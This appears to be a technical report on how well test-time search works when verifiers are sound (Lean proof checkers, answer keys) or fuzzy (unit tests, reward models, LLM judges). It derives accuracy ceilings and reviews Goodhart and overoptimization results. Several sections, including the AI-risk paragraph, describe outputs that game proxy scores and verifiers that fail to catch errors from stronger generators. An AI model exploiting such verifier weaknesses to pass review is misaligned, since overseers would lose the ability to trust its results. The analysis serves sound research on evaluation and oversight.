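# Sound and fuzzy verifiers: what search gains in mathematics and code show about open-ended work

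## What a verifier does, and what makes one sound

A language model draws its output piece by piece from a probability distribution, so the same prompt sent a hundred times can produce a hundred different proofs, programs or essays, some better than others. A common way to get better results is to collect many attempts and keep a good one. The generator is the model that produces the attempts. The verifier is anything that scores, accepts or rejects an output, and it can be a program, a second model or a person. Test-time search means using more computation when running a model, by producing and checking many attempts or partial attempts.

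The clearest gains from this practice are in mathematics and programming, where a machine can often check an answer strictly and with little computation. Such checks are rarely available for research, persuasion and long office tasks.

### Three ways to search

The simplest form of search is resampling, which draws one attempt at a time until the verifier accepts one. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling through Resampling*, distinguish this from ranking, which compares attempts with one another. A resampling verifier tests each attempt on its own against some standard, and the search may end without an accepted attempt.

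The usual form of ranking is best-of-N, in which the generator produces N outputs and the system keeps the one the verifier scores highest. The system therefore returns an output even when all N are wrong. The verifier is typically a reward model, which is a model trained to predict which outputs people prefer or which answers are correct.

Search can also work inside a single solution, using a process reward model that scores each step and not only the end. The generator proposes several first steps, the process reward model scores them, and the system drops the weak ones and extends the rest, repeating this until the solution is complete. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, built their process reward model without human labels. They had the generator finish the problem many times from each step, and used the results to estimate how likely that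 step was to lead to the correct answer. Training therefore uses known answers, but the trained model can score steps on problems without stored answers.

Two measurements describe how a search went, and both depend on ground truth, meaning whether an output is right or good regardless of any verifier's verdict. Coverage, also written pass@N, is the share of problems for which at least one of N attempts is right. Selection accuracy is the share of problems for which the chosen attempt is right. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction, using the terms coverage and precision. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) expresses selection accuracy as the probability that a correct candidate exists times the probability that the system selects it given that it exists. Selection accuracy can therefore never exceed coverage, and it is the figure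 that matters to a user who receives one answer.

### Soundness and completeness

The terminology comes from logic and from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a prover tries to convince a verifier of a claim. *Trust but Verify* (2026) defines completeness as an honest prover's ability to convince the verifier of a true claim. Soundness means that a mistaken or dishonest prover has only a small chance of convincing the verifier of a false claim, and that this chance shrinks with each further round of questions. This report uses "sound" more strictly, for a verifier that never accepts a wrong output (a false positive), though it may reject a right one. A fuzzy verifier gives verdicts that only correlate with quality. Examples include a reward model, another model acting as judge, and a hurried human.

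The two kinds of error have very different effects. If a generator is right on one attempt in five, resampling with a perfect verifier needs five attempts on average. If the verifier misses half of the right answers but never accepts a wrong one, the average rises to ten, but the final answer is still right. If the verifier instead accepts every right answer and one wrong answer in ten, it would accept 20 right answers and 8 wrong ones in every 100 attempts. The search stops at the first accepted answer, which is wrong in 8 cases out of 28, so allowing more attempts cannot raise accuracy above 20 in 28.

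The faulty search even appears to need less compute, because it stops after fewer than four attempts on average. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) reports the same effect in simulations with noisy verifiers, where false positives make a search stop sooner on hard problems.

A verifier can reject some correct answers without harm only if it accepts others. A verifier that rejects everything is sound but useless. Stroebl and colleagues concede that a verifier might in principle reject every correct solution to a problem, but they think it is unclear whether this happens in practice.

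### Five common checkers, from strictest to loosest

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a way of grading them. The grader may have the answers, which someone bringing a new problem to a model lacks. So for each checker, it matters both what we can conclude when it accepts an answer and whether it is available when people use the model or only when researchers grade a benchmark.

The strictest verifier is the proof checker. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. People generally use software for this. Lean is the most popular such software among mathematicians, and its kernel does the checking. The kernel's acceptance of a proof certifies that the formal statement follows from the axioms in use. But Lean cannot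 determine whether that statement is the intended one, as the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains.

This gap occurs in practice. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that compiles and looks correct but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero. That error makes the statement impossible to prove, but other errors make a statement easier to prove than it should be. OpenAI released 290 papers with accompanying Lean code in October 2026, and by Xena's count the code for about 38 of them does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks over 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks and found 398 defects that a machine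 could certify, including false statements and theorems whose assumptions contradict each other, so that anything follows from them.

The kernel is also software and can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, and Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that the disproof exploited a flaw in the official kernel and also passed a week-old copy of an independent kernel through an unrelated flaw. The developers had a fix ready an hour after the report. Lean now ships with four additional kernels and a command that rechecks a proof with all of them (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). For most purposes it is fair to treat Lean as sound about the formal statement, and it can be used as soon as somebody has written that statement down.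 Its check does not show whether the statement is worth proving. *Flood and Harvest* (2026) models a generator with access to such a checker and finds that its errors shift from false statements to trivial ones.

The next kind of verifier, exact-answer grading, compares a final answer with a stored key and does not check the reasoning. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions that had reached the stored answer on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and judged the reasoning faulty in six. They also found one problem whose stored answer was wrong. Rejecting a right answer is a more common error. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifiers used in training, reports that rule-based answer checkers almost never accept a wrong answer in mathematics but reject 7 to 14 percent of right ones, often because of a difference in notation.

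The answer key is close to a sound verifier for final answers, but it is available only at grading. Snell and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their difficulty estimates, one version of which relied on a correctness check that a deployed system would lack. Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, study how to use fewer verifier calls, and in their experiments the search stops when an answer matches the key or a program passes hidden tests. That is a reasonable way to study how many calls a search needs, but nobody could run the same procedure on a problem without a key.

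Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. Passing shows only that the program behaves as expected on those inputs. One task in HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming exercises, is to return the positive numbers in a list. Stroebl and colleagues show a solution that wrongly turns decimals into whole numbers and still passes, because the basic tests contain only whole numbers. Tests can also reject correct programs. Brown and colleagues found that solutions listed as correct failed the tests for 35 of 122 problems in the CodeContests benchmark. A software project may already have tests, but the tests that grade a benchmark are usually hidden from the generator, and Stroebl and colleagues note that human-written tests for a new task are rare in deployment.

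Reward models and LLM judges (language models prompted to grade another model's output) are attractive because they are available everywhere, but their acceptance only predicts that an output is good. Gupta and Joshi cite one comparison on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, where a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4 percent of right ones, while a language model in the same role accepted 33.6 percent of wrong answers and rejected 16.2 percent of right ones. This lean towards acceptance is common, though one reward model in their review accepted only 2 percent of wrong answers and rejected 39.2 percent of right ones. Asking several judges helps less than one might hope. In data Iyengar analyses, a third of the wrong MATH-500 answers got past at least six of eight judges.

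With such verifiers, it helps to distinguish the proxy score, which comes from the verifier in use, from the gold score, which comes from the standard we care about. Overoptimization means selecting so hard for a high proxy score that the gold score stops rising or starts to fall.

The human reader comes last in the order, available at use but slow and expensive. A reader's approval certifies only what that reader could check and took the time to check. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of economic theory research with language models, describes a model raising objections to draft results and a person sorting them. Its author treats a result that survives as supported by evidence but not proved, and acknowledges that errors in the sorting were not measured. Even the strictest checker depends on readers, because someone has to confirm that a Lean statement means what it should. For a recent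 formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, that involves around 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest part of them.

### Ten attempts at one problem

Suppose a model is asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. The answer is 400. The model makes ten attempts, each with a derivation and a final number, plus a Lean proof or a short program where the checker needs one. Two attempts give 400. Five give 300 because they subtract the 500 multiples of 2 and the 200 multiples of 5 without adding back the 100 multiples of 10, which were subtracted twice. The other three give 500, 600 and 800.

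The programs take an upper limit n, and the unit tests try n = 4 and n = 9. The double subtraction makes no difference when n is below 10, so the five faulty programs pass along with the two correct ones. We assume that when a checker accepts several attempts, the system picks one of them at random.

| Checker | Result on the ten attempts | Chance that the chosen answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Lean proof checker | Accepts one right attempt, rejects the other for a syntax error | 100% |
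| Stored answer key | Accepts both right attempts | 100%, but only in a benchmark |
| Unit tests at n = 4 and n = 9 | Accept both right attempts and five wrong ones | 2 in 7, about 29% |
| Reward model | Gives its top score to a fluent derivation of 300 | 0% |
| Reader who skims for a familiar method | Accepts the same seven as the unit tests | 2 in 7, about 29% |
| Reader who counts one block of ten | Accepts both right attempts | 100% |

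By the coverage measure, the model solved the problem in every row, because its ten attempts included a correct one. Selection accuracy on those same attempts ranges from 0 to 100 percent across the rows. A third test at n = 10 would have exposed the five faulty programs, but only if the test writer had thought to include it. Majority voting, a common substitute when there is no checker, would return 300.

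The same pool of attempts also gives coverage at smaller budgets. If c of n attempts are right, Brown and colleagues estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Here that gives 20 percent for one attempt, about 78 percent for five and 100 percent for nine or more. These figures would be the same even if no checker could tell 400 from 300. Real benchmarks also show a gap between coverage and picking the right answer. On one sample of competition problems, Iyengar puts coverage at 98 percent and majority voting near 43 percent.

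### From checkable tasks to open-ended ones

This report examines the inference that because search improves results in mathematics and code, it will also do so in open-ended work. Few papers assert this outright, but it is easy to draw from the literature. Snell and colleagues open with the goal of self-improving agents that work in open-ended natural language, but run their experiments on high-school competition mathematics. Brown and colleagues name creative writing as an interesting next application, and expect that repeated sampling would work for far more tasks if models could assess their own outputs. Alternatively, they suggest making unstructured tasks checkable, for example by translating an informal mathematical statement into Lean.

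Where no such translation is available, the inference depends on how well the verifier judges. More attempts will probably include a better essay or research idea, just as they include more correct proofs, but a fuzzy verifier then has to find the better one. On these tasks, "right" may have no yes-or-no meaning, and the gold score (whether readers changed their minds, whether the experiment worked) may arrive late or never. The inference can still hold, since even the poor unit tests above raised the chance of a right answer from 20 percent to 29 percent. A fuzzy verifier can help, but researchers need to measure how much, and how hard they can select on it before the gain stops.

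Verifier soundness matters for AI risk because capability in a domain can outrun people's ability to judge the results. This is tolerable where a sound verifier exists. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem fills 13 million lines, but nobody has to read them all to rely on it, provided the statement is right and the kernels agree. Where the verifier is a model or a person, strong search may produce plans and arguments that are better than anyone can confirm, or ones that merely pass, and the reviewer would have trouble telling which. There is some evidence that a fixed checker gets worse at this as generators improve. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a verifier without access to the answers rejected 68 percent of a weak generator's wrong outputs and only 17 percent of a strong one's. Iyengar finds that wrong programs from stronger models pass fixed checks more often on three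 coding benchmarks. For verifiers that give a score, however, he traces the effect to the acceptance threshold, which people can adjust if they have some correctly labelled examples.

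## What theory predicts when the verifier makes mistakes

The limit of 20 right answers in 28 in the earlier resampling example follows from a general formula. The formula has only three inputs: p, the probability that a single attempt is right; t, the probability that the verifier accepts a right answer; and f, the probability that it accepts a wrong one.

### The ceiling on resampling

An attempt is right and passes with probability pt, and it is wrong and passes with probability (1 − p)f. A rejected attempt has no effect on the next, so the answer that finally ends the search is a random draw from all the answers that would pass. The probability that it is right is therefore

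pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The number of attempts does not appear in this expression because drawing more attempts does not change the proportion of passing answers that are correct.

A verifier that accepts every right answer (t = 1) and only 1% of wrong ones (f = 1%) can still be unreliable on hard problems. If the generator is right on 10% of attempts, an accepted answer is right with probability 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.009), or about 92%. If it is right on 0.1% of attempts, that probability falls to 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.00999), or about 9%. This is because acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by t/f, here 100, so odds of 1 to 9 become 100 to 9, while odds of 1 to 999 become only 100 to 999. Reaching 90% on the harder problem would take a verifier that accepts about one wrong answer in 9,000. Wrong acceptances therefore do the most damage on hard problems, which are also the ones for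 which people most want to draw many attempts.

Iyengar gives the exact success rate for a limited budget. Write s for the chance that any one attempt passes, which is pt + (1 − p)f. After N attempts, the probability of ending with a right answer is the ceiling multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)^N. For the verifier above, that gives:

| Attempts allowed | p = 10%, perfect verifier | p = 10%, f = 1% | p = 0.1%, perfect verifier | p = 0.1%, f = 1% |
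|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 63% | 1.0% | 0.95% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 92% | 9.5% | 6.1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 92% | 63% | 9.1% |

With ten attempts, the faulty verifier performs almost as well as a perfect one. Iyengar proves that any verifier that accepts every right answer falls short of a perfect verifier by at most N times f. A verifier can therefore look sound in a small trial even when its errors would limit what a large search can achieve.

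A second effect is that, when some problems are easier than others, answers accepted on later attempts are less likely to be right. Suppose half the problems have p = 10% and half have p = 0.1%. Of the answers that pass on the first attempt, 84% are right. Of those that pass on the fiftieth, only about 14% are right, because by then the search has already accepted answers to nearly all the easy problems. Stroebl and colleagues use this mechanism to explain the decline, which occurs even though each attempt is a fresh draw.

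They also conclude that no amount of resampling lets a weak model catch up with a strong one if the strong model's first attempt is right more often than the weak model's accepted answers are. Wrong answers may also do harm. On the harder problem above, if that harm exceeds a tenth of the value of a right answer, the search does more harm than good and the best number of attempts is zero.

### Making the verifier stricter

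Many verifiers give each answer a score, so the user can choose the threshold for passing. A stricter threshold lowers f, and usually t as well. Plotting t against f for every threshold gives the ROC curve. The verifier accepts everything at the curve's top right corner and almost nothing at its bottom left.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *ROC-n-reroll* that, for a given problem, this curve and p fully determine the accuracy of both resampling and best-of-N. As the threshold tightens, t and f both shrink towards zero, but the ceiling formula depends only on their ratio, which approaches the slope of the curve at the bottom left corner. If this slope is m, accuracy with unlimited attempts is mp / (mp + 1 − p). With p = 10%, a slope of 100 gives 92% again and a slope of 10 gives 53%. If some share of right answers scores above every wrong one, the limit is 100%, because a strict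 enough threshold rejects every wrong answer and so makes the fuzzy verifier sound.

Best-of-N and resampling approach the same limit. With the same average compute, resampling gets closer to that limit, provided the curve is concave, meaning its slope never increases as f grows.

Small searches depend on other parts of the curve. With two candidates, best-of-N is right with probability p² + 2p(1 − p)A, where A is the area under the curve, which equals the chance that a random right answer outscores a random wrong one. If p = 10% and A = 0.9, every verifier gives 17.2%. But with the same p and A, the accuracy approached as N grows can be anywhere from 36% to 100% if the curve is concave, and as low as zero if it isn't. Dorner and colleagues prove more generally that results at small N put almost no constraint on results at large N.

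They also saw this happen when they drew 1,000 answers to single questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and had language models score each one. On one question, different verifiers gave almost the same best-of-N accuracy up to three candidates, but their accuracy differed beyond that. On the full GSM8K test set, a small and a large Qwen3 model were equally good verifiers at low compute but differed clearly at higher compute. So if a verifier chooses well among four essays, that is only weak evidence that it will choose well among four hundred.

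### Best-of-N when quality is a matter of degree

A model of open-ended work needs a gold score that varies by degree. In the simplest such model, the proxy and gold scores are jointly normal with correlation r (each follows a bell curve, and a straight line describes their relationship). Both scores are expressed in standard deviations from their averages.

Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, give a short proof of what best-of-N then achieves. The gold score of any output equals r times its proxy score plus a remainder that is independent of the proxy score and averages zero. Picking the output with the highest proxy score reveals nothing about the remainder, which still averages zero for the winner. The expected gold gain is therefore r times the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution:

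| Candidates | Perfect verifier (r = 1) | r = 0.5 | r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 | 0.77 |

At any fixed N, a verifier with r = 0.5 gives half the gain of a perfect one, but making up the difference takes far more than twice as many candidates. To match a perfect verifier choosing among 10 candidates, it needs an expected maximum of 3.08, twice the 1.54 for 10 candidates, and that takes between 500 and 600 candidates. A verifier with r = 0.2 needs about 10,000 candidates to match one with r = 0.5 choosing among 10.

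A simpler formula, N^(1/r²), gives 10,000 candidates for the first of those requirements, which is far too many. It approximates the expected maximum as √(2 ln N), which is accurate only for enormous N. At N = 10 the approximation gives 2.15 instead of 1.54, so the target for the weaker verifier is too high. In simulations with r = 0.5, Reddy and Karmakar found that the formula overstated the required number by 8 to 24 times for targets of 4 to 16 candidates, while the exact calculation was within 3.4%.

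This model never predicts a decline, because the expected gold score is r times the proxy score, even at the extremes. As long as r is positive, adding candidates always raises the winner's expected gold score a little. But the proxy score overstates the gain. With r = 0.5 and 1,000 candidates, the winner's expected proxy score is 3.24 and its expected gold score is 1.62, so anyone judging progress by the verifier would think the search had worked twice as well as it had.

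### What makes quality fall

Quality falls as N grows only if the outputs the verifier scores highest are worse on average than those it scores somewhat lower. Heavy-tailed errors can cause this. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, as with earthquake damage or financial losses.

Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus an independent error, and an output has a proxy score of 10. If the gold score and the error are both standard normal, by far the most likely combination is a gold score of 5 and an error of 5, because a single draw of 10 is much rarer than two draws of 5. Now suppose the gold score is still normal, but the chance of an error larger than x falls only as 1/x³. The chance of an error larger than 10 is then one in a thousand, while a gold score of 5 has a density about 270,000 times lower than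 an average gold score. Nearly every output with a proxy score of 10 therefore has an ordinary gold score and a huge error.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two theorems about selecting outputs whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. (Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) If the error in the score has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the expected quality of the selected outputs improves at first, but returns to the average without selection as the threshold keeps rising. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and quality has no upper bound, expected quality grows without limit as the threshold rises.

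They focus mainly on training, where developers commonly penalise a model for drifting from its original behaviour. This penalty also fails when errors are heavy-tailed. If one output in a thousand is overscored by 10,000 points, the average score rises by 10, but the penalty is small because the other 999 outputs are unchanged.

*Whether or Where?* (2026) tested how heavy the tail of the error distribution must be to matter at realistic budgets. It simulated best-of-N with up to 512 candidates, several error distributions and six levels of correlation between proxy and gold. Normal errors never produced a decline in quality. Errors from the t-distribution, a bell curve with an adjustable tail, produced one at all six correlations when the tail was heavy (2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom). At 10 degrees of freedom the results were borderline, and at 30 quality kept rising throughout the range.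 Higher correlation moved the downturn and made it milder but did not remove it. Where the size of the error varied between outputs, best-of-N could end up below random choice, and a verifier could fail with a rank accuracy as high as 0.828. A verifier that orders outputs well on average can therefore still misjudge the ones it ranks highest.

Bounded scores, such as a grade from 0 to 10, cannot have heavy tails in the strict sense. For these, *Best-of-Tails* (2026) argues that the number of outputs scoring near the maximum should determine how aggressively to select.

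Where answers are simply right or wrong, the ROC curve gives the condition. Dorner and colleagues prove that more candidates can hurt only if the curve is non-concave, which means that somewhere on the scale a higher score goes with a lower chance of being right. This can happen without any heavy tail. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers right and wrong answers whose scores are both normal. If right answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers spread more widely, accuracy first rises and then falls. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

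N = exp(d² / 2e²)

where d is the lead of right answers in average score and e is the difference between the two spreads. With d = 2 and e = 0.5, that is about 3,000 candidates. With d = 1 it is about 7. A judge that gives dull but correct work steady marks, and gives bold errors either very high or very low ones, would fit this description.

### Errors that favour bad outputs

The errors discussed so far have mostly been noise that affects good and bad outputs alike. But a verifier can also overrate a particular kind of bad output, such as a confident derivation with a hidden mistake. Selecting by the verifier's scores then systematically favors these outputs, and training on the scores also teaches the generator to produce more of them.

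*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through a small example with a handful of possible outputs whose probabilities and true rewards are known. When the proxy overrates rare, bad outputs, the true reward under best-of-N rises from 0.31 to about 0.68 as N grows, then falls towards 0.10 as the search finds the worst of them more reliably. When the proxy's largest error is on a common output, the true reward falls from the start. The second case is easier to catch because a few dozen samples would reveal the error. In the first case, early results are good because the search has not yet found the overrated outputs.

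Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study dependence between error and quality more generally. If the two are jointly normal and quality varies more than error, expected quality keeps rising with stronger selection, and dependence changes only how fast it rises. Among the highest-scoring outputs, however, the correlation between score and quality shrinks to zero. They also construct a heavy-tailed case in which large errors tend to occur on poor outputs. In this case, strong selection drives quality down to its minimum, whereas with independent errors quality would only return to average.

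Light tails offer no protection if the verifier's errors depend on the quality of the output. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the verifier scores exceptional outputs exactly but mediocre ones with noise. Mediocre outputs then reach high scores more often than exceptional ones do, and gains from selection stop. Kwa and colleagues think something similar happens in practice. Scores from the two open reward models they tested looked light-tailed, but other researchers had measured overoptimization in reward models. Dependence would explain both findings. However, their test covered only two fairly small models, and they had to infer the errors from the scores.

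### When more samples hurt

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) bound the damage from verifier errors without assuming any particular distribution. They describe the verifier by its mean squared error over the generator's own outputs, ε², and the generator by a coefficient C that measures how rarely it produces answers as good as those of some better comparison model. (They call this coverage, in a different sense from pass@N.) If good answers make up one output in a thousand and the comparison model produces only those, C is 1,000.

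Leaving out constants and logarithms, they show that best-of-N falls short of the comparison model by at most

C/N + √(N ε²)

The first term shrinks with N because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term grows because best-of-N can return an output up to N times as often as the generator produces it, which can magnify errors on rare outputs. Suppose a reward model scores outputs from 0 to 1 and is nearly exact, except that one output in 10,000 is worthless and receives a perfect score. Its mean squared error is only about 0.0001. The bad output appears in 0.1% of pools of 10 candidates, but in 63% of pools of 10,000, and best-of-N selects it whenever no other candidate has a perfect score.

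The best N lies in between, growing roughly as (C/ε)^(2/3). Huang and colleagues prove that for any error level, there are problems on which best-of-N's shortfall grows as √(N ε²). These are worst cases, and a given reward model may do better. In practice, nobody knows the turning point in advance, and it can differ from one prompt to the next. More cautious selection rules can avoid the decline, but for any method that works from samples and scores, there are problems on which the shortfall is at least ¼√(C ε²). This floor rises tenfold if good answers become a hundred times rarer, so hard problems again fare worst.

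### Why an imperfect verifier can still be worth having

None of this shows that people would do better without a verifier. The main alternative is imitation, which means training a model on worked solutions from experts or from earlier searches. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches when both get the same number of training examples and may use outputs up to length H. The imitation methods get expert solutions to copy, while the verifier-based method gets the model's own attempts, marked for correctness. A simple verifier-based method beats every imitation method by a factor that grows as √H when data and output length increase together, so outputs a hundred times longer would widen the gap about tenfold.

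This is because correct solutions to one problem differ in length, style and order, and a model trained to imitate them must use its limited data to learn all that variation. A verifier only has to learn which attempts succeed. The result therefore requires the base model's correct solutions to be varied. The model must also have a reasonable chance of beating its own average by a clear margin (a condition the theory calls anti-concentration), since otherwise a verifier would have no better attempts to pick out.

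These conditions seem at least as plausible for essays or research as for mathematics. But Setlur and colleagues also assume that somebody can correctly mark each training attempt as a success or failure, which is harder for open-ended work. Their verifier is imperfect only because it has seen a limited number of these marks. If hurried readers supply the marks, the verifier also learns their mistakes, so the theorem no longer shows that verification wins.

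### How well the assumptions hold

Repeated attempts by one model on one problem are independent draws, so the first assumption of the ceiling formula is reasonable for a single problem, but it is a mistake to apply it to an average across problems. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solves problems in a sample from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them, but the actual figure is 61% because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. With p = 27% and f = 1%, the formula predicts that 97% of accepted answers are right, yet on those 44 problems nearly all of them would be wrong. Adding another generator does not necessarily help, because the solve rates of this model and Gemma-7B have a correlation of 0.80 across problems.

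Calling the verifier repeatedly on the same answer can lower the ceiling, because an answer that has fooled a judge once will probably fool it again. Suppose 30% of wrong answers each fool a judge 70% of the time and the rest never do, while every right answer passes 90% of the time. With p = 20%, one call per answer gives a ceiling of 52%. A majority vote over very many calls passes all the right answers and all the deceptive ones, and the ceiling drops to 45%. Iyengar shows that voting lowers the ceiling exactly when it raises false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. With real judges, voting met this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

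The error rates t and f also change with the problem and the generator. Iyengar found that wrong programs from stronger models pass fixed tests more often, while Stroebl and colleagues found that a weak model's passing programs are more often wrong. These findings can both be true because the share of accepted answers that are wrong depends on p as well as f. For a weak model with p = 20% and f = 10%, 29% of accepted answers are wrong, compared with 7% for a strong model with p = 80% and f = 30%.

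Rates that vary by problem can also make a verifier look better than it is. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, Iyengar finds that a verifier gives higher scores to attempts on easier tasks. Across all tasks, a right attempt outscores a wrong one 79% of the time, but within a single task it does so only 75% of the time. Best-of-N compares only attempts at the same task, so the 75% figure is the relevant one.

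When a verifier scores unfinished work, its errors can also build up from step to step. A search that has a 99% chance of keeping a good path at each step has only a 37% chance of still having it after 100 steps. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that such seemingly harmless errors can make standard methods fail, and proposes backtracking as a remedy.

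The correlation model describes the verifier with one number, r, and its predictions have been too high in some tests and too low in others. In one of Reddy and Karmakar's experiments on writing small programs, a verifier with r of about 0.5 delivered only 32% of a perfect verifier's value at 4,096 candidates. Language models judging real code had r of about 0.12 but delivered 74% at 32 candidates. Selection depends on the order of the best few outputs, whereas an ordinary correlation averages over all of them. Using a rank correlation instead cut the median prediction error for the code judges from 79 percentage points to 4, though a sizeable error remained for the small programs.

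Measuring quality may also take more than one number. Suppose an essay's gold score weighs accuracy and fluency equally, the two are independent, and a reader notices only fluency. The reader's score still has a correlation of 0.71 with the gold score. Picking the reader's top-scoring essay out of 1,000 raises the expected gold score by 2.3 standard deviations, but all of the gain is in fluency. On average, the chosen essay is no more accurate than one picked at random, and the gold score alone would not show this.

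### The error rates theory cannot supply

All these results are predictions from known error rates, and none of them provides the rates for a reviewer of research proposals or a model that predicts persuasion. The rates that matter most are also the hardest to estimate, because the outcome of a large search depends on how often bad outputs get the very highest scores, and an ordinary sample contains few outputs with such scores.

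Even a simple accept-or-reject verifier takes considerable work to measure. To be 95% confident that f is below 1%, a tester needs to see the verifier reject about 300 outputs known to be wrong without accepting any. For the one-in-9,000 rate required by the hard problem at the start, the number is about 27,000. In mathematics, a tester with an answer key can label that many outputs in minutes. But finding out whether a research idea is any good may take an experiment, and the tester would have to run one for every label.

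## Search gains measured with proof checkers and exact answers

Because answer keys and tests make labelling so cheap, competition mathematics and programming were the natural place to find out what large searches achieve.

### Ten thousand attempts per problem

Brown and colleagues ran the simplest possible search in 2024. They gave a model the same prompt repeatedly, kept the attempts separate, and measured coverage. Two Llama-3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, made 10,000 attempts at every problem in four sets: 128 grade-school word problems from GSM8K, 128 harder problems from MATH, 130 MATH problems already stated in Lean, and the programming contest problems in CodeContests. On SWE-bench Lite, which asks for repairs to real software projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct made up to 250 attempts at each problem.

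Coverage rose steadily on all five. With enough attempts, each of these models overtook the first-attempt score of GPT-4o, then a much stronger model. The steepest rises, some of them from extra runs with even smaller models, began close to zero:

| Problems | Model | Checker | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Pythia-160M | Stored answers | 0.27% | 57% (10,000) |
| CodeContests | Gemma-2B | Hidden tests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000) |
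| SWE-bench Lite | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | The project's unit tests | 15.9% | 56% (250) |

The best system of the time solved 43% of SWE-bench Lite with one attempt per problem. Unit tests can pass wrong programs, so the 56% result is somewhat less reliable than a count of Lean proofs. Search could also be cheap. With five attempts per problem, the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the software problems for $10.80 in total, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% with one attempt each for $51.

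For most models and tasks, coverage after k attempts roughly followed the curve exp(ak^b), where a and b are negative numbers fitted to the data. Each tenfold increase in attempts divides the logarithm of coverage on this curve by the same factor. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 82.9% of the MATH problems with 100 attempts and 98.4% with 10,000. A curve through those two points has a factor of about 3.4 and puts coverage near 95% at 1,000 attempts. The fit was loose in places, most visibly on the Lean problems.

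Brown and colleagues also tried choosing among the attempts without an answer key, using a majority vote, the highest score from a reward model, and a vote weighted by those scores. All three methods levelled off at around 100 attempts. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts on MATH, coverage rose by more than 15 percentage points, while the best method's accuracy rose from 40.5% to 41.4%. After 10,000 attempts, the model had produced a correct answer to 126 of the 128 problems, but the best method chose a correct answer for only 53.

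Voting fell short because the problems that a large search newly covers are those where right answers are rare, and a rare answer doesn't win a vote. Rarity doesn't explain why the reward model also fell short. It ranked high on a public leaderboard for judging reasoning, and most of the right solutions were well argued, so it had sound reasoning to detect. But it was one small reward model from 2024, so its result is weak evidence of how well the best verifiers choose today.

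### A proof checker inside the search

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that uses Lean at every step of a proof, not only at the end. Lean displays the state of an unfinished proof, meaning what one may assume and what remains to be proved. A neural network with 3 billion parameters takes this state, proposes several next steps and estimates how many more steps the proof will need. Lean carries out each proposed step and either rejects it or returns the new state. A tree search concentrates on the branches that look promising, and when a step splits the goal into parts, the search has to prove all of them. Lean's kernel then checks the finished proof.

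The estimate of remaining steps is a fuzzy verifier, but it only guides the search. A wrong estimate makes the system waste time or miss a proof, but it can't make the system accept a false one.

AlphaProof learned by attempting to prove or disprove about 80 million formal statements, which a language model had translated from about a million ordinary problems. For the hardest test problems, it also writes variants of the target problem during the test, such as simpler or more general versions, tries to prove them, and trains on the proofs Lean accepts. The table shows the share of problems solved with different amounts of computing per problem, measured in time on one TPU, Google's AI chip. The last two rows include training on variants.

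| Computing per problem | High-school competitions (miniF2F) | Past International Mathematical Olympiads, without geometry | Undergraduate Putnam competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
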